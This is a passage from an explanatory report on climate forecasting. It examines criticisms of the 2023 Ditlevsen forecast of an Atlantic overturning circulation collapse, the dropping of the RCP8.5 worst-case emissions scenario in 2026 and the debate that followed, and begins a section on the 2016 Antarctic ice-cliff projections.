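| The same with the critics' own code | not given | 2042–5108 |
| Critics' Bayesian version | 2122 | 2055–2512 |

All eight rows use the same equation and the same temperature dataset.

### The penalty term

The critics' versions come from Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. Their coauthors include Niklas Boers, who had earlier published evidence that the AMOC was losing stability, and Christof Schötz, whose statistical criticism contributed to the retraction of the 2024 income study.

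The penalty is a term that the Ditlevsens added to their maximum-likelihood calculation to discourage very small values of the constant A. Small values of A go with late tipping dates, so the penalty also discourages late dates. The original code also forbade any value of A below 0.1. When Morr and colleagues reran the calculation with no penalty, the upper end of the interval rose from 2109 to 2834, or to 5108 after they improved the code, while the lower end barely changed.

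A penalty can be a sensible way to keep a calculation from producing absurd values. The Bayesian version, which starts from explicit assumptions about each constant, includes a milder penalty, and its range is still more than six times as wide as the published range.

Morr and colleagues also tested whether the method's 95% interval contains the true date 95% of the time, using records simulated from the Ditlevsens' own equation with a known tipping date. With a true date of 3924 and a small A, the interval almost never contained it. The share rose to about 45% after they removed the limit on A. The interval contained the true date much more often when the simulations used values near the Ditlevsens' estimates, but nobody knows whether those estimates are right. In simulations where the circulation tipped in 2174, about 15% of the records produced intervals at least as early as the published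 one.

These failures concern only statistical uncertainty, because the simulations take the equation to be correct.

### An equation that always tips

A larger problem is that the equation has a tipping point whatever values its constants take. If λ is rising at all, it reaches zero on some date. Fitting the equation can therefore show when the circulation would tip if it is going to, but not whether it will.

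A slightly more flexible equation can do both. Take

dx/dt = μ + rx − x³

and let μ fall slowly from zero. If r is 1, a system in its upper state changes gradually until μ reaches −0.385, when that state vanishes and x drops from about 0.58 to −1.15. If r is −1, the same fall in μ moves x smoothly from 0 to about −0.34, and it never jumps however far μ falls. A researcher who fits this equation lets the data choose between the two cases.

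Morr and colleagues fitted a cubic equation of this kind to the Ditlevsens' proxy. It matched the record at least as well as the original equation, and did better by 10 points on AIC and 5 on BIC, two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra constants. The best-fitting version had no tipping point, and the weakening continued along a smooth curve.

They then simulated 1,000 records over the same period with this version, which never tips, and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. In three-quarters of the records, variance and autocorrelation rose enough to pass the Ditlevsens' test for warning signs. The estimated collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century.

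So a world with no approaching collapse could produce both the observed warning signs and the published forecast. The Ditlevsens supported their equation with a plot showing that its errors behaved as expected, but simulated records from the non-tipping equation also passed this check. A good fit to the past could not distinguish the two equations, just as forty years of data could not distinguish a straight decline from a curved one.

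This result doesn't show that the AMOC is safe, because the cubic equation is also a drastic simplification, and its smooth curve is an extrapolation. The two equations give similar results for the 151 years before 2020 but different results after it, and the published interval doesn't account for any of that difference.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, had already found the same weakness with a simpler test. They simulated a system that cannot tip, with a drifting average and random disturbances that lasted longer over time. The Ditlevsens' method returned a tipping date in all 10,000 runs. However, it was the best of the three methods they tried when the data came from the equation it assumes.

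They also pointed out that the fit's estimated recovery time before 1924 is about four months, whereas in climate models the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. Such a short recovery time may describe the sea surface better than the deep circulation that the forecast is about.

### What a wrong equation does to the date

A system can have a tipping point without exactly following the Ditlevsens' equation, which is exact only very close to the threshold. Johannes Lohmann, who works at the same institute as Peter Ditlevsen, worked out the consequences for several simple systems in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025). The straight-line method always predicts the tipping point too early in one common type of equation with two stable states, and always too late in a model of sea ice.

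Lohmann then built a model in which water sinks at two places in the North Atlantic, one near Greenland and one further east. Depending on conditions, one site can shut down before the other, or both can fail at once. Different measurements from the same simulated ocean gave different dates, and some gave no warning of a total collapse. A researcher could not tell from the warning signs whether one site or the whole circulation was about to fail. Morr and colleagues raise a similar worry about the real ocean, because the subpolar gyre may have its own tipping point.

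Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, produced the first simulated collapse in a widely used global climate model by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. An earlier version of their paper, *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023), tested the Ditlevsens' procedure on the model's sea temperatures. One stretch of 130 model years gave an accurate date for the collapse, but most stretches of 150 years did not. The real record is 151 years long, and nobody can tell whether it would give an accurate date.

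*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) reports a similar exercise with data from the South Atlantic. The simulated circulation tipped in model year 1758. Saltiness at selected points gave a date close to that, but temperature gave 1959, two centuries late. Neither gave a useful estimate from data before about model year 1300. Simulated data from the two lines across the Atlantic where instruments monitor the real circulation gave an inconsistent date.

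### Other proxies and other records

The estimated collapse date depends heavily on the choice to subtract twice the global warming. A reviewer asked the Ditlevsens to try subtracting it once and three times. Subtracting it three times changes the corrected estimate by only three years, but subtracting it once delays the estimate by 58 years, to 2123. The Ditlevsens wrote that their overall conclusions did not change, but 2123 lies outside their own 95% interval, and subtracting the warming once is the established version of this proxy.

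Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average ocean warming from their North Atlantic temperature record for two reasons. Northern seas warm faster than the average, and a factor of 1.95 gave the best match to a handful of direct measurements of the Atlantic circulation made between 1957 and 2004. Morr and colleagues looked at the Pacific at similar latitudes, where the circulation has no comparable effect, and found that it had warmed about 1.02 times as fast as the world's oceans. When they repeated the comparison with the direct measurements, the best factor was 0.29 or 0.92, depending on how they lined up the two records. They conclude that nobody has a good reason to prefer two, but not that one is the right number.

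They also found that the Ditlevsens had omitted a step in weighting the temperature data by area and had included patches of sea ice, where the water stays at freezing point whatever the currents do. After they corrected both, the proxy no longer passed the Ditlevsens' first test for significantly raised variance and autocorrelation. If that holds up, it undermines the evidence for a warning of collapse as well as the predicted date.

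Ships took few temperature measurements in the nineteenth century, and HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, fills the gaps with a method that pulls uncertain values towards the average. If the filled-in record captured 80% of each temperature swing in the 1880s and all of it in the 1980s, the variance would rise by 56% with no change in the ocean. In the Ditlevsens' equation, which keeps the random disturbances at the same strength, a rise that large would mean the circulation had moved about 60% of the way to its threshold.

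The real artefact may be smaller, but other datasets fill the gaps differently and show different trends. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' method and proxy to one of these, ERSSTv5, and got a collapse date in the 3000s. With another common proxy, which compares temperatures in the North and South Atlantic, the date was later than 4700. For some versions of a third dataset, almost a quarter of the estimates were infinite, meaning no collapse.

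### The Ditlevsens' reply

The reviewers had raised an early form of these objections with the Ditlevsens before publication. One complained that the manuscript lacked "any critical reflection" on its assumptions. The Ditlevsens answered that the reviewer had found the "Achilles' heel" of every confidence interval. They wrote that researchers can calculate confidence once they assume a model, but cannot calculate how reliable the model itself is. They thought it best to make few and simple assumptions.

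The published paper repeats this caveat, stating that the results assume the equation is approximately correct and that the true uncertainty is larger. That is hard to reconcile with its prediction of the tipping "with high confidence". The equation's simplicity is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because even a short equation makes a strong assumption if it requires the system to tip.

The Ditlevsens had a stronger reply to a reviewer who suggested that the growing swings might come from more variable weather. They said that variance and autocorrelation should rise together if the system is really slowing down, and that both did in their record. Checking for both would catch some false alarms, but not the records that Morr and colleagues simulated from the non-tipping equation, in which both often rose.

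The Ditlevsens also defended their assumption that λ rises linearly. The logarithm of the atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration, which largely determines the gas's warming effect, has grown almost linearly since industrialisation. Ben-Yami and colleagues accept this for the past but point out that it would continue only under the highest of the standard emissions scenarios. When a reviewer asked whether "business as usual" in the draft meant that scenario, the Ditlevsens answered that the phrase was deliberately vague because they had assumed only a linear rise. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about future emissions, although the Ditlevsens did not specify a scenario.

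### Warning signs without a date

When the paper came out, Boers told Science Media Centre Spain that the data supported the claim that the AMOC had been losing stability, but that the uncertainties were far too large to predict the year or even the decade of a collapse. In 2024, Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for errors in the temperature records and still found a significant slowing, but the same errors gave collapse dates from 2050 to infinity. Extending a trend to zero requires much better data than estimating the trend.

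Some critics of the date accept the warning of an approaching tipping point. Boers and Ben-Yami later joined Shin, Oh and colleagues in writing *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025).

Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, then looked for the same signs in 27 climate models simulating the period since 1850. None showed critical slowing down in the subpolar temperature proxy, although the observations do. Boers infers that nothing else in the models' physics can produce the signal, so the observed signal probably reflects a change in the real AMOC. If so, the models make the circulation look too stable. But the models' temperatures have no gaps to fill, so this comparison alone can't rule out an artefact in the observed record. The models may also lack some other cause of the signal.

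Researchers also disagree about whether the circulation has already weakened. *The AMOC is weakening* (Caesar 2026), a review co-written by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute, concludes that several lines of evidence together strongly support a slowdown caused by global warming. According to Thierry (2026), who followed the journal's open peer review, two referees disagreed, one of them urged rejection, and the editor advised against resubmitting.

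### The physical models and the IPCC

Climate models offer a separate line of evidence because they calculate the movement of water, heat and salt from physical laws. The IPCC's sixth assessment concluded that the AMOC would very likely weaken this century and, with medium confidence, that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, a model study from June 2026, notes that although none of the latest models showed such a collapse, the IPCC had lowered its confidence from "high" in earlier assessments.

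The IPCC's finding conflicts with a mid-century collapse but does not rule it out, because medium confidence is not a probability. The Ditlevsens wrote that the models may be too stable because modellers tune them to the recent climate and because the models represent salinity, the sinking of water and the melting of ice poorly.

Most of the projections omit meltwater from Greenland. Lohmann lists simulations in which the AMOC collapsed when modellers added between 0.125 and 0.5 million cubic metres of fresh water per second. If all of Greenland's ice melted under high emissions, it might release 0.07 million on average and 0.16 million at its peak. At 0.3 million, the ice would run out after 290 years. So meltwater alone may be too little, or may stop too soon, to cause a collapse, although its effect would add to that of warming.

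After 2100, however, deep water stops forming in the North Atlantic in some models that continue to 2300 or later, and the circulation becomes weak and shallow, in a few cases even with low emissions. Drijfhout, Rahmstorf and their co-authors (2025) described such shutdowns following a collapse of deep mixing. They later corrected the paper because the likelihoods in its last paragraph didn't match those in its results. Such likelihoods are the share of model runs in which the circulation shuts down. That share isn't the probability of a real shutdown, because the models share code and errors and were not chosen as a random sample of possible oceans.

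Headlines tend to treat a large slowdown as a collapse. The Independent's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse now 'almost inevitable'* (2026) reported a study, led by Valentin Portmann, that projected a slowdown of 42% to 58% by 2100. Losing half of the circulation would be very serious, but whether it would lead to a shutdown depends on where the threshold is, which nobody knows. Another model study found that the circulation weakened in every case but never collapsed. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber told Science Media Centre Spain that this was good news, but that the weakening alone should still cause concern.

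### What 61 experts agreed on

In June 2026, 61 specialists from 11 countries met to compare views. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarises their discussions, using notes, recordings and a survey of the participants.

| Broad agreement | Broad disagreement |
|---|---|
| The AMOC will weaken as the world warms | Whether it has already weakened since about 1850 |
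| About 20 years of direct measurements are too few to isolate a human-caused decline | Whether the cool patch in the North Atlantic is a reliable proxy for it |
| Evidence that it collapsed completely in the distant past is weaker than scientists once thought | Whether it can or will tip under realistic human influence |
| Statistical early warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world | |

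Three of these entries bear directly on the 2023 forecast, because the Ditlevsens relied on early warning signs, on the cool patch as a proxy, and on an equation that assumes tipping. The experts broadly agreed that the warning signs were unreliable, partly because of false alarms, but were divided about the proxy and the equation. They considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state and did not reject the possibility of a collapse, but they disagreed over how likely warming is to push the circulation from one state to another.

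The doubt about past collapses matters because those events are the closest thing to a real-world test. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) argues that forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes can check their methods against many earlier cases, while nobody has watched a warming climate tip an ocean circulation.

Workshop participants also questioned simulations that force a collapse by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic, as van Westen and colleagues did. Warming may affect the circulation mainly by making it harder for the ocean to release heat, so the participants wanted researchers to test for tipping points by raising simulated carbon dioxide instead.

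### Ruling out a grave risk

Responding to the 2023 paper, Rahmstorf told Science Media Centre Spain that a single study provides limited evidence, but that several approaches now pointed the same way, and that a collapse was a risk people would want to rule out with 99.9% certainty. His argument does not depend on the paper's predicted date. Scientists normally ask for strong evidence before they accept that something will happen, but Rahmstorf asks for strong evidence that a collapse won't happen, because the damage would be so large.

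This is a sound reason to take the risk seriously. Nobody has come close to showing that the chance of a collapse is below one in a thousand, and the IPCC's medium confidence doesn't show it. Uncertainty about the date isn't reassuring, because the methods that failed to support a date of 2065 also can't show that a collapse will never happen. Morr and colleagues, who want scientists to stop giving the public a time frame for collapse, also call for immediate action on climate change.

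The argument is less useful for deciding how much to do. Suppose a collapse would cost 10 trillion dollars and some measure would certainly prevent it. If the chance of collapse is 0.1%, the measure is worth up to 10 billion dollars. At 5% it is worth up to 500 billion, and at 50% up to 5 trillion. Someone who knows only that the chance is above 0.1% can justify spending 10 billion dollars but not 5 trillion. Many other grave dangers can't be ruled out with 99.9% certainty either, so a government that has to choose among them needs some idea of how likely each one is.

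Rahmstorf has since made a forecast. *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* quotes him in April 2026 as saying that he made the burden-of-proof argument when the chance of a shutdown seemed to be about 5%, and that "now it looks like it's more than 50%." That argument does not support the forecast, which needs its own evidence. Two months later, the workshop's participants could not agree whether the AMOC would tip at all under realistic conditions. The quoted figure also comes without a date or a definition of shutdown, so nobody could score it.

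The case for acting without a probability is strongest when the action is worthwhile anyway. Cutting emissions reduces the pressure on the circulation wherever the threshold is, and it limits other damage too. Better monitoring is cheap by comparison. In 2024 Rahmstorf gave Iceland's environment minister a letter from 44 climate scientists urging the Nordic Council to support research and action to prevent a collapse, according to JPI Oceans' *AMOC at the crossroads, Arctic Circle Assembly 2025* (2025). Researchers from Sweden's weather institute and others in the region have since asked for stronger emission cuts, better monitoring and more preparation, according to SMHI's *Nordic report highlights risks linked to AMOC tipping* (2026).

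The lack of a date matters most for preparation. A Nordic city that builds a heating network in 2030 to last 60 years would want to design it for a much colder climate if the AMOC is likely to tip in 2065, but doing so would waste money if the likely date is 2834.

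## The worst-case emissions scenario that was dropped as implausible

The Ditlevsens' collapse date implicitly assumes the highest standard emissions scenario, which was RCP8.5 from 2011 and later its successor, SSP5-8.5. In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for climate models dropped this level of emissions as implausible.

RCP8.5 is an assumption, so it can't fail the way the 1960 population forecast did. But a great many climate projections depend on it, and many of them reached the public without any mention of that condition.

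### What RCP8.5 assumed

RCP8.5 is named for the radiative forcing it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. In its 2013 report, the IPCC projected that under this scenario the world would be about 4.3°C warmer by the end of the century than before industrialisation, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

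Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, described a world that could get there. It has 12 billion people in 2100, slow income growth and no climate policy. Energy efficiency improves by 0.5% a year, half the historical rate, so by 2100 the world needs about two-thirds more energy for the same output than it would at the historical rate. Low-carbon technology improves slowly, easily accessible oil and gas become scarce, and people turn to coal, even making liquid fuel from it. Total energy demand almost triples and coal use rises almost tenfold. (Later writers put the coal increase in the 8.5 scenarios at between five and 6.5 times, partly because they counted from a more recent and higher level.)

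A tenfold rise in coal use over a century seemed less strange in 2011 than it does now. It requires growth of about 2.3% a year, and world coal use had just grown by nearly 50% in a decade, or about 4% a year. Solar and wind power were still expensive in most countries.

Climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010, in time for the IPCC's 2013 report. Climate models take so much computing power that modellers can run only a few scenarios, and they wanted those few to produce clearly different amounts of warming. Researchers therefore chose four levels of forcing that spanned the range in the published literature: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. A very high scenario is useful to modellers even if it is unlikely, because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation.

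*The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that RCP8.5 lay at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. This percentile ranks RCP8.5 among the scenarios modellers had chosen to run and does not mean it had a one-in-ten chance of happening.

### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that included no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show a world without climate action tended to pick it. Riahi and colleagues had also called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant it was at the high end of such cases, and Riahi later told Hausfather that the wording should have been clearer.

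A fuller set of scenarios might have corrected the impression. Energy modellers had planned to publish one in time for the 2013 report, but it appeared only in 2017. Only one of its five storylines about population, growth and technology could reach a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre without climate policy, and the middle storyline reached about 6.5.

By then hundreds of papers had described RCP8.5 as business as usual. The error also affected estimates of what climate policy could achieve. The four original scenarios came from different models with different assumptions about population and technology, and their developers had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three. A study that treats the difference in damage between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as the benefit of climate policy also counts the effects of those different models and assumptions.

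### The same projection with its scenario named

The news site ScienceAlert reported in a headline that half the world's beaches could be gone by 2100. *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026) links to it as an example of research that uses worst-case scenarios, but the headline doesn't mention one.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. Warming in 2100 was 4.7°C under SSP5-8.5 and 2.9°C under the new medium scenario, in which governments keep the policies they had in 2025. The forecast "World to warm by 4.7°C" therefore becomes "World would warm by 4.7°C if coal use rose several times over, and by 2.9°C under 2025 policies".

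The chance of passing 4°C changes even more. It is about 3% by 2100 under the medium scenario, while the range Hausfather gives for SSP5-8.5 implies roughly 80%. If we assume for simplicity that the world must follow one of the two, the overall chance depends on how likely each scenario is.

| Chance that the world follows SSP5-8.5 | Overall chance of passing 4°C by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 7% |
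| 35% | 30% |
| 100% | 80% |

Calling the high scenario "business as usual" is equivalent to using the last row. The two middle rows use figures from the literature. In a survey cited by Hausfather in 2019, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 at 35%. The two estimates answer slightly different questions, but they show little agreement about the most important number, the scenario's probability.

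### Whether it was plausible

Criticism of the scenario began with its assumption about future coal use. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, traced this assumption to outlooks that relied on estimates of all the coal in the ground. They argued that this reliance had distorted energy scenarios since the 1970s, and called RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely".

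In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome. They wrote that it became "increasingly implausible with every passing year", as quoted in Grist's *That dystopian hellscape keeping you up at night*. Clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing. Roger Pielke Jr., who also criticised the 2024 income study, went further, wanting the scenario removed from research and policy.

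The best-known defence of RCP8.5 came from Schwalm and colleagues in 2020. They pointed out that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's total, as ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* (2020) reports. Total emissions are a sensible measure because they largely determine how much the world warms, but fifteen years is too short a period to provide much evidence about 2100.

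Suppose annual emissions stay at 100 units on one path, and on another start at 100 and rise by one unit every year. After 15 years the cumulative totals differ by only 7%, yet by year 95 annual emissions on the rising path are almost twice as high. Cumulative totals are also slow to show a recent change of direction. Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5. Similarly, the 1960 population formula kept matching total population for decades after the growth rate had begun to fall.

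Another defence was that warming can release carbon from thawing permafrost and other natural stores, so moderate human emissions might lead to higher concentrations than the scenarios allow. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that the projections used by Hausfather and others left this out, and that warming above 4°C was therefore hard to rule out without strong emission cuts.

Carbon-cycle feedback is real, but available estimates suggest it is too small to make RCP8.5 a likely outcome. When researchers let climate models calculate carbon dioxide levels from RCP8.5's emissions, forcing was about 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. The feedback would have to add about 4 to raise a middle scenario to 8.5. Those models represented permafrost poorly, so the true increase may be larger. Hausfather's more recent calculations allow for uncertainty in the carbon cycle and give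 a 3% chance of passing 4°C under current policies, which is a fair measure of how much of Mann's point still holds.

Some of the argument was only about whether to call the scenario "business as usual". Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the label but thought that doing so was "just not very substantive". That is true for physicists who use a strong forcing to study how the climate responds, but planners deciding how high to build a city's sea wall may have only the label to help them judge how seriously to take the projection.

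### The April 2026 decision

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios for CMIP7, the seventh round of a project in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also found that many of the old low-emissions scenarios no longer matched events, because emissions did not start falling in 2020.

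The specialists who dropped the scenario define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so calling it implausible means they judged its likelihood negligible. They call plausibility a subjective judgement, give no probabilities, and accept that the real future may lie outside their range. Because the group was large and put its drafts through several rounds of review, its judgement is good evidence that few experts expect emissions that high, but it doesn't prove that such emissions are impossible.

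In the new high scenario, governments abandon climate policies, countries turn inward and renewable energy costs stop falling. Van Vuuren and colleagues set its emissions "as high as plausible" and say it is not a business-as-usual scenario.

| | SSP5-8.5 | New high | New medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | None | Rolled back | Frozen at 2025 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 126 | 55 | 34 |
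| Total, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The warming figures come from Hausfather's simple model, because the full climate models have only begun their runs. The 5–95% range is 2.6°C to 4.4°C for the new high scenario and 2.2°C to 3.9°C for the medium one.

The high scenario still has two weak points that its designers acknowledge. It leaves out the damage that climate change would do to economies, which might reduce emissions. It also assumes that the world will burn considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves, the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices. That amount is below estimates of total fossil fuel resources, but critics objected to the amount of coal burned in RCP8.5 on similar grounds.

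### The warming now expected

Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief in May 2026 that the world was heading for 2.5°C to 3°C of warming. Other recent estimates are similar, although they vary with which policies are counted as current.

| Source | Assumption about policy | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hausfather | Policies in force in 2025 continue | 2.9°C |
| Pielke | Emissions stay near today's level | 2.7°C |
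| Climate Action Tracker | Current policies and action | 2.6°C |
| Pielke | Emissions fall by about 1% a year | 2.1°C |

The two Pielke figures come from *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026), which keeps only scenarios whose emissions growth between 2005 and 2050 is close to a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Each row uses a different IEA projection. The method is a reasonable way to find what follows from present trends, but it excludes any future in which policy changes sharply. Van Vuuren and colleagues likewise warn against treating their medium scenario as the most likely one.

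Only part of the fall from 4.7°C to about 3°C is progress. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) compares current policies with the average of published no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C. By that measure, policy and cheaper technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C. The other degree or so comes from having started with a scenario that was never likely. Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know what would have happened without the changes in policy and technology. As a rough check, similar estimates by Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors government policies, fell by 1°C between 2015 and 2026.

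### The politics of May 2026

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the United Nations' "top climate committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Several newspapers and broadcasters repeated the claim that the IPCC had created the scenario or quietly withdrawn it.

In Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) answered that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and had published nothing calling one wrong. Independent modelling groups design them, and the IPCC assesses the research that uses them. *Factcheck* also points out that scenarios are not predictions, so a high one is not wrong just because emissions follow a lower path.

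That last answer is correct about the people who built RCP8.5, but it barely covers how the scenario was later described. People who read for a decade that RCP8.5 was business as usual were reading a prediction, whatever its designers intended. The factcheck does acknowledge that some papers used the label, and it quotes van Vuuren calling it incorrect.

A White House order of May 2025 was more accurate than the president's post. It said that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome was misleading, which most of the scenario's designers would accept. The mistake in 2026 was to infer that if the worst scenario is implausible, warming is not a serious problem. The estimates of 2.5°C to 3°C of warming don't depend on RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster note that rolling back climate policy and keeping coal plants open, as the Trump administration is doing, would move the world towards the new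 high scenario.

### The dispute over the new high scenario

The modellers released the emissions data on 1 September 2026, and within a week Pielke (2026) tested the new high scenario in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* In that scenario, coal use in 2100 is 1.5 times its 2025 level, which Pielke judged extreme but plausible.

Pielke objected to the high scenario's carbon intensity, the amount of carbon the world emits for each unit of energy. Carbon intensity has fallen by about 0.4% a year since 1900. The scenario follows that trend until 2050, when the decline stops. By 2100 its carbon intensity is 27% above the extended trend, so emissions from the same energy use that year would be about a fifth lower if the trend continued.

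A scenario meant to test the upper limit has to depart from trends somewhere, so the departure alone doesn't make it implausible. But Pielke is right that the designers published no formal analysis of plausibility, and a sudden change in 2050 needs an explanation. The stalled renewable costs and policy reversal that the designers describe could explain it, but they would explain a gradual slowdown starting now at least as well.

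Later that month the argument turned to the period after 2100. On 22 September the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather wrote in the *New York Times* that current policies gave the world about a 25% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. The next day, in *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) accused them of bringing back RCP8.5 indirectly. The new high scenario emits about as much carbon dioxide by 2150 as RCP8.5 does by 2100, and ends up with about the same warming.

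Both sides agree on that arithmetic but disagree about whether emissions after 2100 belong in a statement about where the world is heading. Energy models produced the paths to 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues used simple rules to extend them further, because they thought assumptions about society become too uncertain after 2100. They built the extensions to study slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets.

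Hausfather's case rests on sound physics, because the planet keeps warming until net carbon dioxide emissions reach about zero, even if that happens after 2100. But the 25% reflects only uncertainty about how strongly the climate might respond to one assumed emissions path. It doesn't include the chance that governments will keep their 2025 policies for 75 years and that emissions will then follow the extension for another 50. Pielke's complaint about the word "forecasts" is therefore fair, and the claim needs the condition "if emissions continue like this."

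### What happens to earlier projections

A projection made with RCP8.5 is as sound now as when it was published, provided that readers remember it assumes RCP8.5 emissions. But the date has lost support, so an impact that a study projected for 2100 under RCP8.5 should no longer be presented as something to expect by 2100. This applies to the 62% income loss in the retracted 2024 study, which also had faulty data. It also weakens the Ditlevsens' estimate, since pressure on the Atlantic circulation that rises more slowly would reach any threshold later.

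Many of the findings remain usable if they are tied to a level of warming instead of a year. Suppose a study using RCP8.5 found that a region would have 40 dangerously hot days a year once the world was 3°C warmer, and that this would happen in the 2060s. If the world reaches 3°C around 2110, as in the new medium scenario, the region still gets roughly 40 such days a year, but about fifty years later. The IPCC has also raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming, so a lower temperature forecast doesn't reduce expected damage as much as it might seem to.

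This conversion works best for things that respond quickly to temperature, such as heatwaves and heavy rain. It works less well for results that depend on local population or wealth, because RCP8.5 has 12 billion people in 2100 and the new medium scenario about 10 billion. Projections for the next two or three decades change little.

Under the new high scenario, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate responds strongly to emissions, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7* by the IAMC, the consortium of groups that produce such scenarios.

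Ice sheet projections are the hardest to convert. Ice sheets respond over centuries, so the sea level at 3°C of warming depends on how long the world has been that warm. It also depends on whether the ice has a threshold that even a middle scenario would cross.

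## The 2016 forecast of rapid sea-level rise from collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs

Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by 58 metres, but between 1992 and 2017 it lost only enough to raise them by about 8 millimetres. In 2013 the IPCC's middle estimate of Antarctica's contribution by 2100 was 4 cm under RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario. DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, projected that Antarctica could add more than a metre under the same scenario.

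The jump in projected sea-level rise came mainly from two processes that other models left out. Meltwater splits the floating ice around the coast, and the cliffs left behind then collapse under their own weight, one after another. Nobody has seen such a chain of collapses spread through an ice sheet. Robert DeConto and David Pollard argued that it could happen, based on the limited strength of ice and evidence of very high seas in the distant past. Later researchers have tested both arguments.

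### How a cliff could keep collapsing

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock hundreds to thousands of metres below sea level. At the coast, the ice flows out over the water and floats as an ice shelf. The shelves hold back the ice behind them by pressing against the sides of bays and shallow spots on the sea floor. Warm seawater can thin a shelf from below, and warm air can destroy it by melting its surface, because the meltwater fills cracks and forces them open. The Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up suddenly in 2002 after meltwater had covered it.

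Once an ice shelf has gone, the ice sheet ends in a cliff. Ice floats with about a ninth of its thickness above water, so ice heavy enough to rest on the sea floor must rise above the surface by at least an eighth of the water's depth. The cliff is at least 75 m high in 600 m of water, 125 m in 1,000 m and 175 m in 1,400 m. The sea pushes back only against the part under water, and DeConto and Pollard assumed that cracked glacier ice can support a cliff of at most about 100 m above water. In much of West Antarctica the bed slopes down inland, so each collapse could expose a taller cliff, a process glaciologists call marine ice-cliff instability. The retreat would stop only when the ice reached shallower ground or a new shelf formed.

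Ice-cliff collapse differs from marine ice-sheet instability, in which the ice flows out faster, rather than breaking, as its edge retreats to where the water is deeper and the ice is thicker. Theory supports marine ice-sheet instability much better, and modern ice-sheet models include it.

A collapsing cliff doesn't always retreat, because the ice behind it is moving towards the sea. If a cliff loses 3 km a year and the ice flows forward at 1 km a year, the front retreats by 2 km a year. If the ice speeds up to 4 km a year, the front advances by 1 km a year. Losing an ice shelf makes the ice behind it flow faster, which also stretches and thins the ice and so lowers the cliff. Much of the later dispute is about whether cliffs collapse quickly enough to retreat despite this faster flow and thinning.

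Today's glaciers offer only indirect evidence for rapid ice-cliff collapse. Cliffs taller than 100 m are very rare, as one would expect if they fail soon after forming. Jakobshavn Glacier in Greenland and Crane Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula both retreated quickly after they lost their floating ice. But Jakobshavn loses so much ice mainly because it flows so fast, and both glaciers sit in narrow fjords, whereas the Antarctic glaciers that matter most have broad fronts.

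### Tuning the model to two warm periods

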